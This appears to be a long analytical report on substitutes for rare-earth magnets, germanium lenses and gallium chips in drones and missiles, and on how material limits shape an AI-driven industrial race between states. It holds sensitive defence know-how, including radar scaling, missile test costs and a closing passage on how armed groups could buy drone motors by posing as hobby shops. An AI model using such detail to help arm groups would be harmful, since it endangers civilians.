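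The Detroit start-up Modal Motors makes the boldest claim. Its investor presentation, *USA Made Motors Without The Need For Rare-Earth Magnets*, says its 130-gram motor is 93% efficient, against 73% for a 150-gram Chinese motor producing the same thrust. Much of the gain seems to come from better coils, which have less than half the resistance of those in the Chinese motor. But the company's "non-rare-earth" range includes samarium-iron-nitrogen magnets, and samarium is a rare earth. A press release, The Droning Company's *Modal Motors to Deliver OR3627-900kV Drone Motors starting Q4 2026* (2026), cites bench tests but no flights.

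### Motors without permanent magnets

A switched reluctance motor has a toothed steel rotor and no magnets. Electronics switch on one pair of coils after another, and each pair pulls the nearest teeth into line. In *Comparative Analysis of PMSMs and SRMs for Drone Applications*, Vigneshwar, Balaji and Prabhu (2025) simulated one of these motors and a motor with magnets, both designed to deliver 500 watts at 6,000 revolutions a minute.

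| | With magnets | Without magnets |
|---|---|---|
| Outer diameter | 56 mm | 64 mm |
| Length of the steel core | 7 mm | 15 mm |
| Efficiency at 6,000 rpm | 86% | 76% |
| Efficiency at 3,000 rpm | 77% | 59% |
| Gap between rotor and coils | 0.2 mm | 0.1 mm |

The magnet-free motor takes up 2.8 times the volume and draws about 12% more battery power at full speed. Its rotor must also spin a tenth of a millimetre from the fixed part without touching it, which is hard to guarantee in a cheap drone that vibrates. Vigneshwar and colleagues have not yet built either motor.

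Cars can carry the extra weight more easily. Carmakers already sell two alternatives to magnet motors, according to Nedelea's *Every EV Motor Type Explained*: induction motors, in which the fixed coils induce currents in the rotor, and motors whose rotor has powered coils. But Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *EV motors and systems* finds that no alternative has come close to displacing magnet motors at scale, and that demand for rare earths in electric car motors grew 16% in 2025.

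Carmakers have had more success using smaller magnets. The Toyota Prius motor contained 1.2 kilograms of magnet in 2004 and about half a kilogram in 2017. The German supplier ZF is developing a drive that spins at up to 30,000 revolutions a minute, partly to reduce magnet use (Heptinstall, 2026, *Ultra-fast 30,000-rpm motor can make your future EV lighter and cheaper*). Power is torque times speed, so a faster motor can deliver the same power with less torque and a smaller magnet. A quadcopter can't use such a fast motor without adding gears, because its propellers sit directly on the motor shafts and have to turn far more slowly.

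Using fewer magnets in electric cars could still help drone makers. Electric cars use at least 60,000 tonnes of magnets a year, so cutting that by 1% would free 600 tonnes, which is more than enough for 7 million small quadcopters.

### Replacement magnets in 2026

Makers add dysprosium to magnets to offset the coercivity, or resistance to demagnetization, that the magnets lose when hot. In the motor of a hybrid car, they run at about 450 kelvin (177°C), according to *Micromagnetics of rare-earth efficient permanent magnets* (2019). The most mature way to save dysprosium is to put it only near the surfaces of a magnet's grains, where an opposing field usually begins to reverse the magnet. Dysprosium in the middle of a grain does little good, and it lowers remanence because its magnetic moments point against those of the iron. According to Blackburn, remanence falls from about 1.3 to 1 tesla.

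Diffusing dysprosium or terbium into a finished magnet along its grain boundaries gives similar protection with much less of the scarce metal. It works best in magnets a few millimetres thick, which suits small motors. Factories already use the method, though the equipment is hard to get outside China.

Two Japanese companies, Aichi Steel and Sawafuji Electric, have built a drone motor without dysprosium. Magnetics Magazine's *Aichi Steel’s Magfine alloy used in development of new drone motor* reports that the motor weighs 30% less than conventional ones and flew in a battery-powered drone and a hybrid one. Some of the weight saving comes from aluminium windings. The magnets are made of neodymium-based powder set in plastic, so the motor avoids heavy rare earths but still needs neodymium. The British motor maker YASA plans something similar for cars, with a 13-kilogram motor of about 1,000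 horsepower that contains no heavy rare earths, according to Dexter (2026), in *Те же 1020 л.с. с 13 килограммов массы*, a Russian report.

Other researchers are replacing part of the neodymium. Ames National Laboratory's *CMI-developed LaNd magnet patented* describes a magnet in which lanthanum, a more plentiful rare earth, replaces a quarter of the neodymium. In the laboratory, its energy product reached about 295 kilojoules per cubic metre, similar to that of an entry-level neodymium magnet.

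#### Iron nitride

Iron nitride magnets need no rare earths, but they have taken longer than their maker, Niron Magnetics, hoped. Niron told Adamas Intelligence that it was aiming for a 1.5-tesla magnet in 2023. In September 2026, it was raising the steel frame of a factory in Sartell, Minnesota, and had just secured an investment from Honda, according to the company's *News & Press*.

Accounts differ on whether iron nitride magnets have reached the market. In *Niron Magnetics brings rare earth-free magnets to US market*, a Niron executive told Cushman that the company had already "developed and commercialised" its magnets. In *Considerations on Iron Nitride Enabled Rare Earth Free Hybrid Variable Flux Machines*, the Karlsruhe engineers Kesten, Brodatzki and Doppelbauer still called the technology experimental in 2026 and thought it was not yet on sale. Both could be right if Niron sells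 early, weaker magnets. The engineers' earlier paper, *Potential Analysis of Iron Nitride Magnets in (Hybrid) Variable Flux Machines*, notes that the best published values come from films a few nanometres thick, not solid blocks.

The Karlsruhe simulations also show why low coercivity matters. In one motor with a peak torque of 25 newton-metres, the iron nitride magnets stayed fully magnetised only up to about 17 newton-metres. Beyond that, the coils began to demagnetise them. A drone pilot who used full throttle to dodge an obstacle could weaken the motors for the rest of the flight. However, the simulated motor is a type that changes the strength of its magnets on purpose, so a motor designed to protect them might do better.

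Military and robotic uses are at the design stage. Niron and Moog, which makes actuators for aircraft and missiles, planned to exhibit a rare-earth-free motor at an Army trade show in October 2026. Niron is also designing robot motors with the American firm Bimotal (Niron Magnetics, 2026). In March, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CX-035479* (2026) proposed federal money for Niron to build and test iron nitride motors. These projects have produced no published test in a missile or robot joint.

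#### Manganese-bismuth and tetrataenite

Rallabandi, Ozpineci and Kumar report in IEEE Spectrum that a motor with manganese-bismuth magnets needs 60% more volume and 65% more weight than a neodymium one for the same torque. On an FPV drone with four 56-gram motors, that would add about 145 grams. The material is better suited to uses where weight hardly matters, such as pumps and fans. Ames National Laboratory's *Scientists Develop Rare Earth Free Magnet for Use in Industrial Motors* (2025) similarly notes that many factory motors don't need the strength of rare earth magnets.

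Tetrataenite is an alloy of iron and nickel that occurs in some meteorites, and TechSpot's *BMW, GM, and startups are rethinking EV motors to reduce rare-earth dependence* lists it among the most closely watched candidates. Its magnetism depends on iron and nickel atoms settling into alternating layers. A test proposed by Antropov, Pradhan and Belashchenko (2026), in *Reliability of AI/ML Computational Searches for Magnetic Materials*, helps to explain why nobody makes it in bulk. It compares two temperatures in kelvin:

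**ratio = temperature below which the atoms prefer to be ordered ÷ temperature above which they can move freely**

The ratio is the temperature below which the ordered arrangement is stable, divided by the temperature above which atoms move freely, which is roughly half to two-thirds of the melting point. If the ratio is above 1, a furnace can produce the ordered material. Iron-nickel's layered arrangement is stable only below about 590 kelvin, but its atoms move freely only above 850 to 1,140 kelvin, so its ratio is 0.5 to 0.7. The iron-nickel in meteorites still became ordered because it cooled over millions of years.

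### What AI has found so far

AI can screen far more compounds than any laboratory could make. A public database now includes about 45,600 compounds that GNoME, a Google DeepMind model, predicts to be stable. *Accelerated discovery and design of Fe-Co-Zr magnets with tunable magnetic anisotropy* (2025) used machine learning to predict 9 stable and 81 nearly stable compounds of iron, cobalt and zirconium. A compound predicted to be stable may still be impossible to make, or may not be a useful magnet once made.

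The second problem affected one of GNoME's compounds. For *Experimental investigation of magnetic properties of MnFeCo4Si2 discovered by GNoME*, Naganuma and Kitagawa (2026) melted manganese, iron, cobalt and silicon together and baked the result for four days at 800°C. The crystal structure matched the prediction, and the material stayed magnetic up to 1,039 kelvin. But its coercivity was only 3.7 oersteds, compared with about 12,000 for a neodymium magnet. It loses its magnetism too easily to serve as a permanent magnet, though it may suit a transformer core.

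Antropov and colleagues ran into the first problem when they searched a machine-generated database for rare-earth-free compounds with high magnetisation, resistance to heat and a strongly preferred direction of magnetism. Twelve compounds came close, but the database describes idealised crystals in which every atom sits in its assigned place. When the team allowed atoms of different metals to swap places, all twelve failed.

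Antropov and colleagues also examined Fe₃CoB₂, an earlier product of AI-guided search. *AI and Quantum Simulations for the Discovery of Rare Earth Free Magnets* (Xia, Sakurai and colleagues, 2025) explains that iron-cobalt alloys are strongly magnetic, but their cubic crystals give the magnetism almost no preferred direction, so it flips easily. Adding a light third element such as boron can change the crystal and give the magnetism a stronger preferred direction. Xia and Sakurai's group reported in 2022 that it had made Fe₃CoB₂ and measured promising values. Antropov and colleagues calculate that the compound's iron and cobalt atoms would settle into the predicted order only below about 120 to 170 kelvin, which is far too cold for the atoms to move. If this calculation is right, the sample must have had a less regular structure than predicted.

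Newer systems are built to design magnets with less rare earth rather than none. *Crystal-structure design by agentic AI in a language of motifs* (2026) describes AI agents that assemble crystals from known building blocks and keep a little rare earth to fix the direction of magnetization. The candidates checked against known magnets belonged to families already in the agents' starting data, so they show that the method produces plausible designs but are not discoveries.

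The best results so far come from linking AI to a laboratory. In a British project, the company Materials Nexus used an AI model to propose new alloys every three months. A team in Sheffield made and measured them, then fed the results back into the model. According to the University of Sheffield's *Collaboration rapidly develops rare-earth-free materials*, this could cut development from about five years to one. The partners printed a small demonstration piece from the leading alloy but published no magnetic values with the announcement. Faster AI would shorten the search further, but someone would still have to make the magnets in quantity and test them in motors.

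### Recycling

Recyclers can expose old magnets to hydrogen, which makes them crumble into a powder that can be pressed into new magnets without going through a separation plant. Dissolving the magnets and separating the elements again takes longer but works on mixed scrap.

An attack drone scatters its magnets when it explodes, so recycled material has to come from civilian products. Most electric cars are too new to scrap, and recyclers have to find and remove the small magnets in hard disks and appliances one product at a time. Factory waste is easier to collect. Wafer makers recover gallium from their waste, and lens makers recover germanium in much the same way. Reusing it makes existing supply last longer but adds little new metal once deliveries stop.

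### Lenses with less germanium

The best replacement for germanium in a thermal camera is chalcogenide glass, which contains selenium, sulphur or tellurium instead of oxygen. Some of these glasses also contain germanium, so designers need a germanium-free recipe to avoid it completely.

| Lens material | Passes infrared up to | Refractive index | Germanium by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanium | about 14 µm | 4.0 | 100% |
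| Germanium-arsenic-selenium glass | 12–14 µm | 2.5 | about 31% |
| Arsenic-selenium glass | 12–14 µm | 2.8 | none |
| Silicon | about 7 µm | 3.4 | none |

The germanium-bearing glass is also less dense than the metal, so a lens of the same size contains about a quarter as much germanium. Seven million cameras with two such lenses each would need about 18 tonnes of germanium instead of 70. Lenses made of arsenic-selenium glass would need no germanium, but China is also a leading producer of arsenic metal.

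Glass bends infrared light less than germanium does, so the surfaces of a glass lens have to curve nearly twice as strongly, and a sharp image may require an extra lens. But manufacturers can press glass into shape in a hot mould, which is quicker than cutting crystals, and glass lenses stay in focus better as the temperature changes. Glass is therefore a good substitute for germanium in cheap thermal cameras.

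Silicon is a poor lens material for most drone cameras, although very thin silicon lenses let through enough light for tiny, low-resolution sensors. Silicon works well at wavelengths of 3 to 5 micrometres, where many missile seekers operate, but detectors for that range usually need a cooler that costs more than an FPV drone.

### Radio chips with less gallium

Replacing gallium nitride with gallium arsenide would make a gallium shortage worse. In a gallium nitride chip, the gallium is in a layer about 2 micrometres thick on a wafer of another material, whereas a gallium arsenide wafer is itself nearly half gallium by weight. A standard 150-millimetre gallium arsenide wafer holds about 31 grams of gallium, compared with about 0.2 grams in a gallium nitride layer on a wafer of the same size. Even if a factory wasted nine-tenths of its gallium while growing that layer, it would use only about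 2 grams per wafer.

Silicon amplifiers are the only ones that avoid gallium, and they suit low power and lower frequencies. A drone's video transmitter emits a few watts at most, usually below 6 gigahertz, so a designer can use silicon and accept somewhat shorter range or battery life.

Radars lose much more. For a radar made of many small transmitting and receiving elements,

**range ∝ (number of elements³ × power per element)^(1/4)**

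The number of elements is cubed in the radar range equation because each one adds power, narrows the beam and enlarges the area that catches the echo. If a substitute chip delivered a fifth of the power, range would fall by a third. To restore it, the designer would need 71% more elements, which would mean a larger antenna, more cooling and perhaps a different truck. At the frequencies many missile defence radars use, silicon would often deliver less than a fifth of the power.

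### Do cheap drones tolerate worse materials?

Many people in the industry assume that a drone built to fly once can use inferior parts, and this is true for heat resistance and lifespan. A missile may sit in storage for ten years or more and must then work immediately, in desert heat or at high altitude. An FPV drone may fly within weeks of leaving the factory, so it can use magnets without dysprosium, plastic-bonded magnets and cheap moulded lenses.

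Motors with weaker magnets have to be bigger and heavier to do the same work. This affects a quadcopter more than a missile, because a quadcopter has to lift its own motors, while a missile's fin motors are a small part of its weight. However, a bigger motor may not fit inside the missile's body. UST Media reports that makers of motors for uncrewed vehicles are looking at ferrite and other weaker magnets. These make the most sense in ground robots and boats, which don't need their motors to stay airborne.

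#### Why an old missile is harder to change than a new drone

The parts of a missile depend closely on each other. A heavier fin motor moves the missile's centre of gravity and responds more slowly, so engineers have to adjust the guidance software and check how the missile behaves across its full range of speeds and altitudes. They also have to shake, heat and freeze the new part, age it artificially to predict how well it will last in storage, and get the customer to approve the changed design.

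Proof by firing is expensive. If every test succeeds, the number needed to show with 90% confidence that a weapon works at least 95% of the time is

**n = ln(0.10) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 45**

A test that uses up 45 FPV drones at $500 each costs $22,500. The same test with interceptors at $4 million each would cost $180 million, so missile makers rely on laboratory tests and a few launches, which take longer to plan and analyse. Changing a chip can be slower still, because the factory may first have to spend 18 to 30 months qualifying new crystal-growing tools.

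A drone builder can fit a different motor, adjust the flight controller and fly the same afternoon. If the new part performs badly, the next batch can use another. In the United States, official approval slows this process, and a new motor also has to meet the Pentagon's sourcing rules. In June 2026 the Air Force tested quickly built small drones at Edwards Air Force Base in California, partly to get them onto the Pentagon's approved list faster (Grant, 2026, *Motors assembled at Tobyhanna Army Depot power drone to world-record flight*).

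An army at war could waive some of these tests for missiles too, at the risk of more failures. Armies would save the most time by qualifying a second magnet or chip in peacetime, while the original is still available for comparison.

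## What the limits mean for shifts in military power driven by AI

American companies make the strongest AI models, while Chinese companies make most of the world's magnets and small motors. A country that leads in AI but depends on a rival for its machines may gain less military power than its lead would otherwise give it. Some researchers think AI would remove this obstacle by running the factories. The first country to automate its industry might then outproduce every rival, unless shortages of parts and materials slowed it long enough for others to catch up.

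### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out this argument in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI. In an industrial explosion, robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages:

1. **AI-directed human labour.** AI follows workers through cameras and microphones, advises them as they work and reorganises whole factories. Workers become about twice as productive, firms improve about threefold, and twice as many people do manual work. Together these changes raise physical output roughly tenfold.
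2. **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots replace the workers and make every part of the next robots. With today's machinery, the number of robots might double in about a year. The most recent doubling took six years.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines copy themselves within days or weeks.

The one-year figure is a rough average of two estimates. In the first, American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half of their plant and equipment, so manufacturing capital could reproduce itself in about two years, or faster if it ran day and night. In the second, a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months, but building new factories lengthens that to about a year.

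Nobody has the technology for the third stage. The first stage could come soon, but its tenfold gain is doubtful for any product whose parts are scarce. Better-organised workers waste fewer motors, but they can't build ten times as many drones from the same supply of motors.

### Binder's calculation

Binder estimates a similar speed in his essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), using government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, even with American production methods from 2017 and no new science.

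For a single industry, whatever output remains after a year's materials and repairs can become new plant:

**growth rate = (output − materials used − replacement of worn-out plant) ÷ plant needed**

Suppose an industry needs $70 of machines and buildings to make $100 of goods a year. It uses $50 of those goods as materials and $8 to replace worn-out machines and buildings. The remaining $42 equals 60% of the value of its machines and buildings, so if the industry reinvests it continuously, output doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.2 years.

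With 398 industries, a computer looks for the mix in which all of them can grow together at the fastest possible rate. Machinery makes up 17% of output in that mix, compared with 1% today. Binder then adds complications one at a time:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Doubling time at today's working hours | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
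| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Time to build and deliver | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Today's economy has a different mix, so it would start more slowly. Electricity output would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Growth depends much less on metals than on oil and gas. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much equipment per tonne, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. The same increase for oil and gas would cut it to 0.23. The appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* proposes that an automated economy could mine and process 50 to 100 times the weight of dysprosium it needs and store or discard the other rare earths.

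Binder shows how fast such an economy could grow if AI did all the work, which he assumes it can. A user who reposted an interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), commented that his analyses show explosive growth is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

### What an embargo would change

Binder treats the country as a closed economy, with no exports and no outside suppliers. His table, however, describes the United States in 2017, when its factories used many imported parts, rather than a country under embargo. If a factory bought a Chinese motor, Binder's model replaces it with one made at home by American methods, whether or not anyone in the country can make it. His result is therefore the speed a country could reach after it had built all the industries it lacks, and it leaves out the time needed to build them. His four-year estimate for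 electricity also assumes that existing trade continues.

The table also divides mining into only a few broad groups, such as iron, gold, silver and other ores, so it cannot show a single rare metal like dysprosium running out while iron remains plentiful. Mining more ore helps only countries that have the right ore, and dysprosium ore is mainly in China and Myanmar.

Magnets would be a far more serious limit on an industrial explosion than on a fleet of attack drones. Binder expects robot production to rise to tens of millions of units within a few years. Twenty million humanoids would need two to four times as much magnet material as plants outside China make in a year. Robots that stand on a factory floor could use heavier motors with ferrite magnets, so a shortage would probably slow the expansion but not stop it.

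In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson accepts that no country makes every essential product, and gives an example in which a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. He thinks a country seeking dominance might accept such a loss or cut its ties gradually. The figure is only an illustration, but even an economy growing at a rate of 0.59 a year would take almost two years to recover from a loss of that size.

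### Two states, one ahead in AI

A country could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the industrial race, a possibility that Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss in the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* China is already investing in the industrial race. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Chinese provinces are funding companies whose AI learns from workers on factory floors. According to the Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap*, the Chinese state is also "organizing demand" for robots by connecting robot makers with users that have factories and purchasing power.

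In the example below, State A gets AI that can run factories one year before State B, but State B has more robots and builds factories faster.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the AI | Year 0 | Year 1 |
| Robots at the start | 500,000 | 2 million |
| Time to build a factory | 2 years | 6 months |
| Growth rate once it has the AI | 0.59 a year | 0.70 a year |
| Doubling time | 1.2 years | 1.0 years |

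B's starting number is based on The Wire China's *Why Washington Needs a Robotics Strategy* (2026), which puts the number of robots in Chinese factories at more than two million. A's number is invented. The growth rates come from Binder's figures for different construction delays, with factories running day and night. For simplicity, B's robot count stays constant until B gets the AI.

| Year | A's robots | B's robots | B's advantage |
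|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 million | 2.0 million | 4.0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 million | 2.0 million | 2.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 million | 4.0 million | 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 2.9 million | 8.1 million | 2.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 9.6 million | 32.9 million | 3.4 to 1 |

A's lead in AI almost halves B's advantage, but A never catches up, and after year 1 it falls further behind. Changing one or two assumptions at a time gives very different results in year 3:

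| Change to the example | A's robots | B's robots | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 million | 8.1 million | B, 2.8 to 1 |
| A builds factories as fast as B | 4.1 million | 8.1 million | B, 2.0 to 1 |
| An embargo costs A one year of growth | 1.6 million | 8.1 million | B, 5.0 to 1 |
| Both start with 2 million robots | 11.7 million | 8.1 million | A, 1.4 to 1 |
| A has a three-year lead | 2.9 million | 2.0 million | A, 1.5 to 1 |
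| Both double every 6 months | 32 million | 32 million | Neither |
| Both double every 4 months | 256 million | 128 million | A, 2.0 to 1 |

In the cases with equal starting numbers or a three-year lead, B still overtakes A after about six and a half years because it builds factories faster.

The faster robots can multiply, the more a lead in AI is worth:

**value of the lead = 2^(length of lead ÷ doubling time)**

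At the six-year doubling time of recent years, a country that is a year ahead has only 12% more robots. With yearly doubling it has twice as many, and with four-month doubling eight times as many. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that doubling times of four to eight months are possible if industry drops everything designed for human workers and returns to some older methods that need less machinery. A slow industrial explosion would therefore favour the country with more factories, and a very fast one would favour the leader in AI.

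B might not have enough chips to run all its robots. The series assumes that matching one human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that a server with eight leading chips provides 30 times that. If each robot needs as much computing as one brain, B's 2 million robots need about 530,000 chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that between 750,000 and a million restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, so a country in China's position could have enough at first. It would need more than that within a year of getting the AI, and more than 2 million by year 3. Estimates of the computing needed to match a brain vary by a factor of 10,000, so chip supply might never limit B, or might prevent it from running its robots from the start.

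### Power that needs few new machines

Some military uses of AI, such as hacking, intelligence analysis and planning, need no industrial explosion because they can run on existing data centres. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate such work first, partly because there are far more records of desk work than of physical work. According to Binder, the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities, days after the model's release.

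A lead in AI would therefore probably show up first in cyber operations and intelligence. It could also slow a rival's production. In the example, a cyberattack that shut down B's factories for six months after year 1 would leave B with about 30% fewer robots from then on. But B could repair its networks and use its own AI to defend them.

AI planning helps an army make better use of the weapons it already has, but the gain is limited by how many it has. An AI that finds twice as many targets doesn't help an army that has run out of missiles. Over a long war, the advantage would shift back towards the country that could replace its losses.

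### Time to negotiate, or a reason to act first

If production takes years to expand, no country can quickly turn an AI breakthrough into an overwhelming robot army. Rivals would have time to copy the technology, build their own factories or negotiate limits. Inspectors can count factories, in person or using satellite images, far more easily than copies of software, so an agreement limiting machines might be easier to verify than one limiting AI.

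The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about numbers of machines. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a further agreement in November on basic guardrails for AI safety.

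The same delay could also tempt a state to act early. An embargo does the most damage at the start, because A also loses the robots that the missing ones would have built. If a cut-off kept A from building 100,000 robots in year 0, A would have almost 600,000 fewer in year 3. China's control over materials will also weaken as new plants open elsewhere, so a Chinese government that feared an American industrial explosion would have reason to use that control soon. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought that even a small nation with a head start could outgrow everyone else, unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

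A also has a reason to hurry, because its position relative to B is best at the end of year 1, just before B gets the AI. An American government in A's place might then consider sabotaging the rival's AI or factories. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to give its owner dominance.

These dangers depend on whether governments believe an industrial explosion is coming. A government that doubts it has little reason to risk a war over it, and an embargo would use up China's bargaining power and speed up foreign investment in replacements. But a government that takes the forecasts seriously would see its opportunity to act shrinking every month. Delay makes the world safer only if governments use it to reach agreements.

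### Trading chips for minerals

Washington and Beijing have already bargained over both limits. In their truce of November 2025, each side suspended some of its export rules, and a month later President Trump decided to allow H200 sales. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would be extended to 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

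The exchange came under strain in November 2026, when Washington tightened its chip controls days before a summit in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). But five days after the summit, the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium and other metals to the United States. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that stricter checks on graphite also remain suspended.

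The 2025 deal suggests that mineral controls hurt the United States quickly. Carmakers stopped work within weeks of the first magnet restrictions, and Washington gave up a rule to avoid wider restrictions. Chip controls work more slowly because China can keep using the chips it already has. The restraint in November 2026 suggests that China also fears what further controls could do. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that stopping the spiral of new export controls was very important for China.

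However, concessions are an imperfect measure of harm. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) describes a divided American Cabinet, so some decisions may reflect which officials won an argument. China's extension also lasts only two months, so China can reconsider soon.

Both governments have bargained mainly over civilian supply, and they still ban sales to each other's armed forces. The truce helps each military mostly through civilian supplies diverted to military use and through the health of the civilian industries it relies on.

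In the two-state example, A shortens its lead by selling chips but can build more machines by buying minerals. If chip sales gave B the AI six months earlier, B would have 42% more robots at any later date. A would gain from the exchange only if the minerals raised its own robot count by more than 42%.

### Taiwan and American allies

Even very fast industrial growth would matter little in a short war. If output doubles every year, it rises by only 19% in three months. A brief war over Taiwan would therefore depend on the weapons each side already had, how well AI helped commanders use them, and existing factories. China's advantage in manufacturing would matter more the longer the fighting lasted.

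Taiwan affects both limits because it supplies American companies with AI chips and with an alternative to Chinese motors and actuators. A blockade would cut off both supplies, and China would probably halt its own exports of minerals and parts at the same time. Chips and motors stored in the United States before a war would help more than factories planned for later.

How much of its AI lead the United States can turn into machines could depend on its allies. Forethought puts the American share of the world economy at about 25%, so a bloc of all other countries could outgrow the United States if they had the same AI. The United States and its allies together have more than half. Davidson expects most manufacturing after human-level AI to be outside the United States, because most workers and factories are elsewhere. American AI might direct production in a German factory, for example, but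 the machines would be in Germany.

American reliance on allies for parts gives those allies bargaining power with the United States but also exposes them to Chinese pressure. Japan, a major supplier of gears and magnets, is already short of Chinese rare earths. If China can pressure Japan into withholding parts, it can slow American production without restricting its own exports to the United States. The Pentagon's goal of a wholly domestic drone supply chain would reduce that risk, but the United States would then have to duplicate what its allies already make.

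### Small states and armed groups

Binder thinks full automation could make population much less important to military power. A small state with automated industry could field far more firepower than a populous one without it, because it would need no workers to build weapons and would need fewer soldiers over time. Many countries have enough raw materials to do this. But a small state would first have to import its robots and machine tools, so a supplier could prevent the buildup by refusing to sell them.

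Countries that build drones from Chinese parts, as Ukraine does, already depend on China for supplies. AI could reduce their need for pilots without reducing their need for those parts. In a regional war, China could reward or punish governments by supplying or withholding parts, without sending weapons of its own.

Armed groups need such small quantities of minerals and parts that world shortages hardly affect them. Ten thousand quadcopters need 40,000 motors, which would cost between $480,000 and $1 million at Chinese prices. Those motors are about 0.04% of the number a former American official thought China makes in a year. Adding the cheapest Nvidia developer kit to each drone would cost about $2.5 million, so a group that wanted autonomous drones would spend more on computers than on motors.

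Beijing could try to stop such sales, but many small companies make the motors, and a buyer can pose as a hobby shop. Mineral controls are even less useful against these groups, because the magnets in all 40,000 motors weigh only 200 to 600 kilograms.
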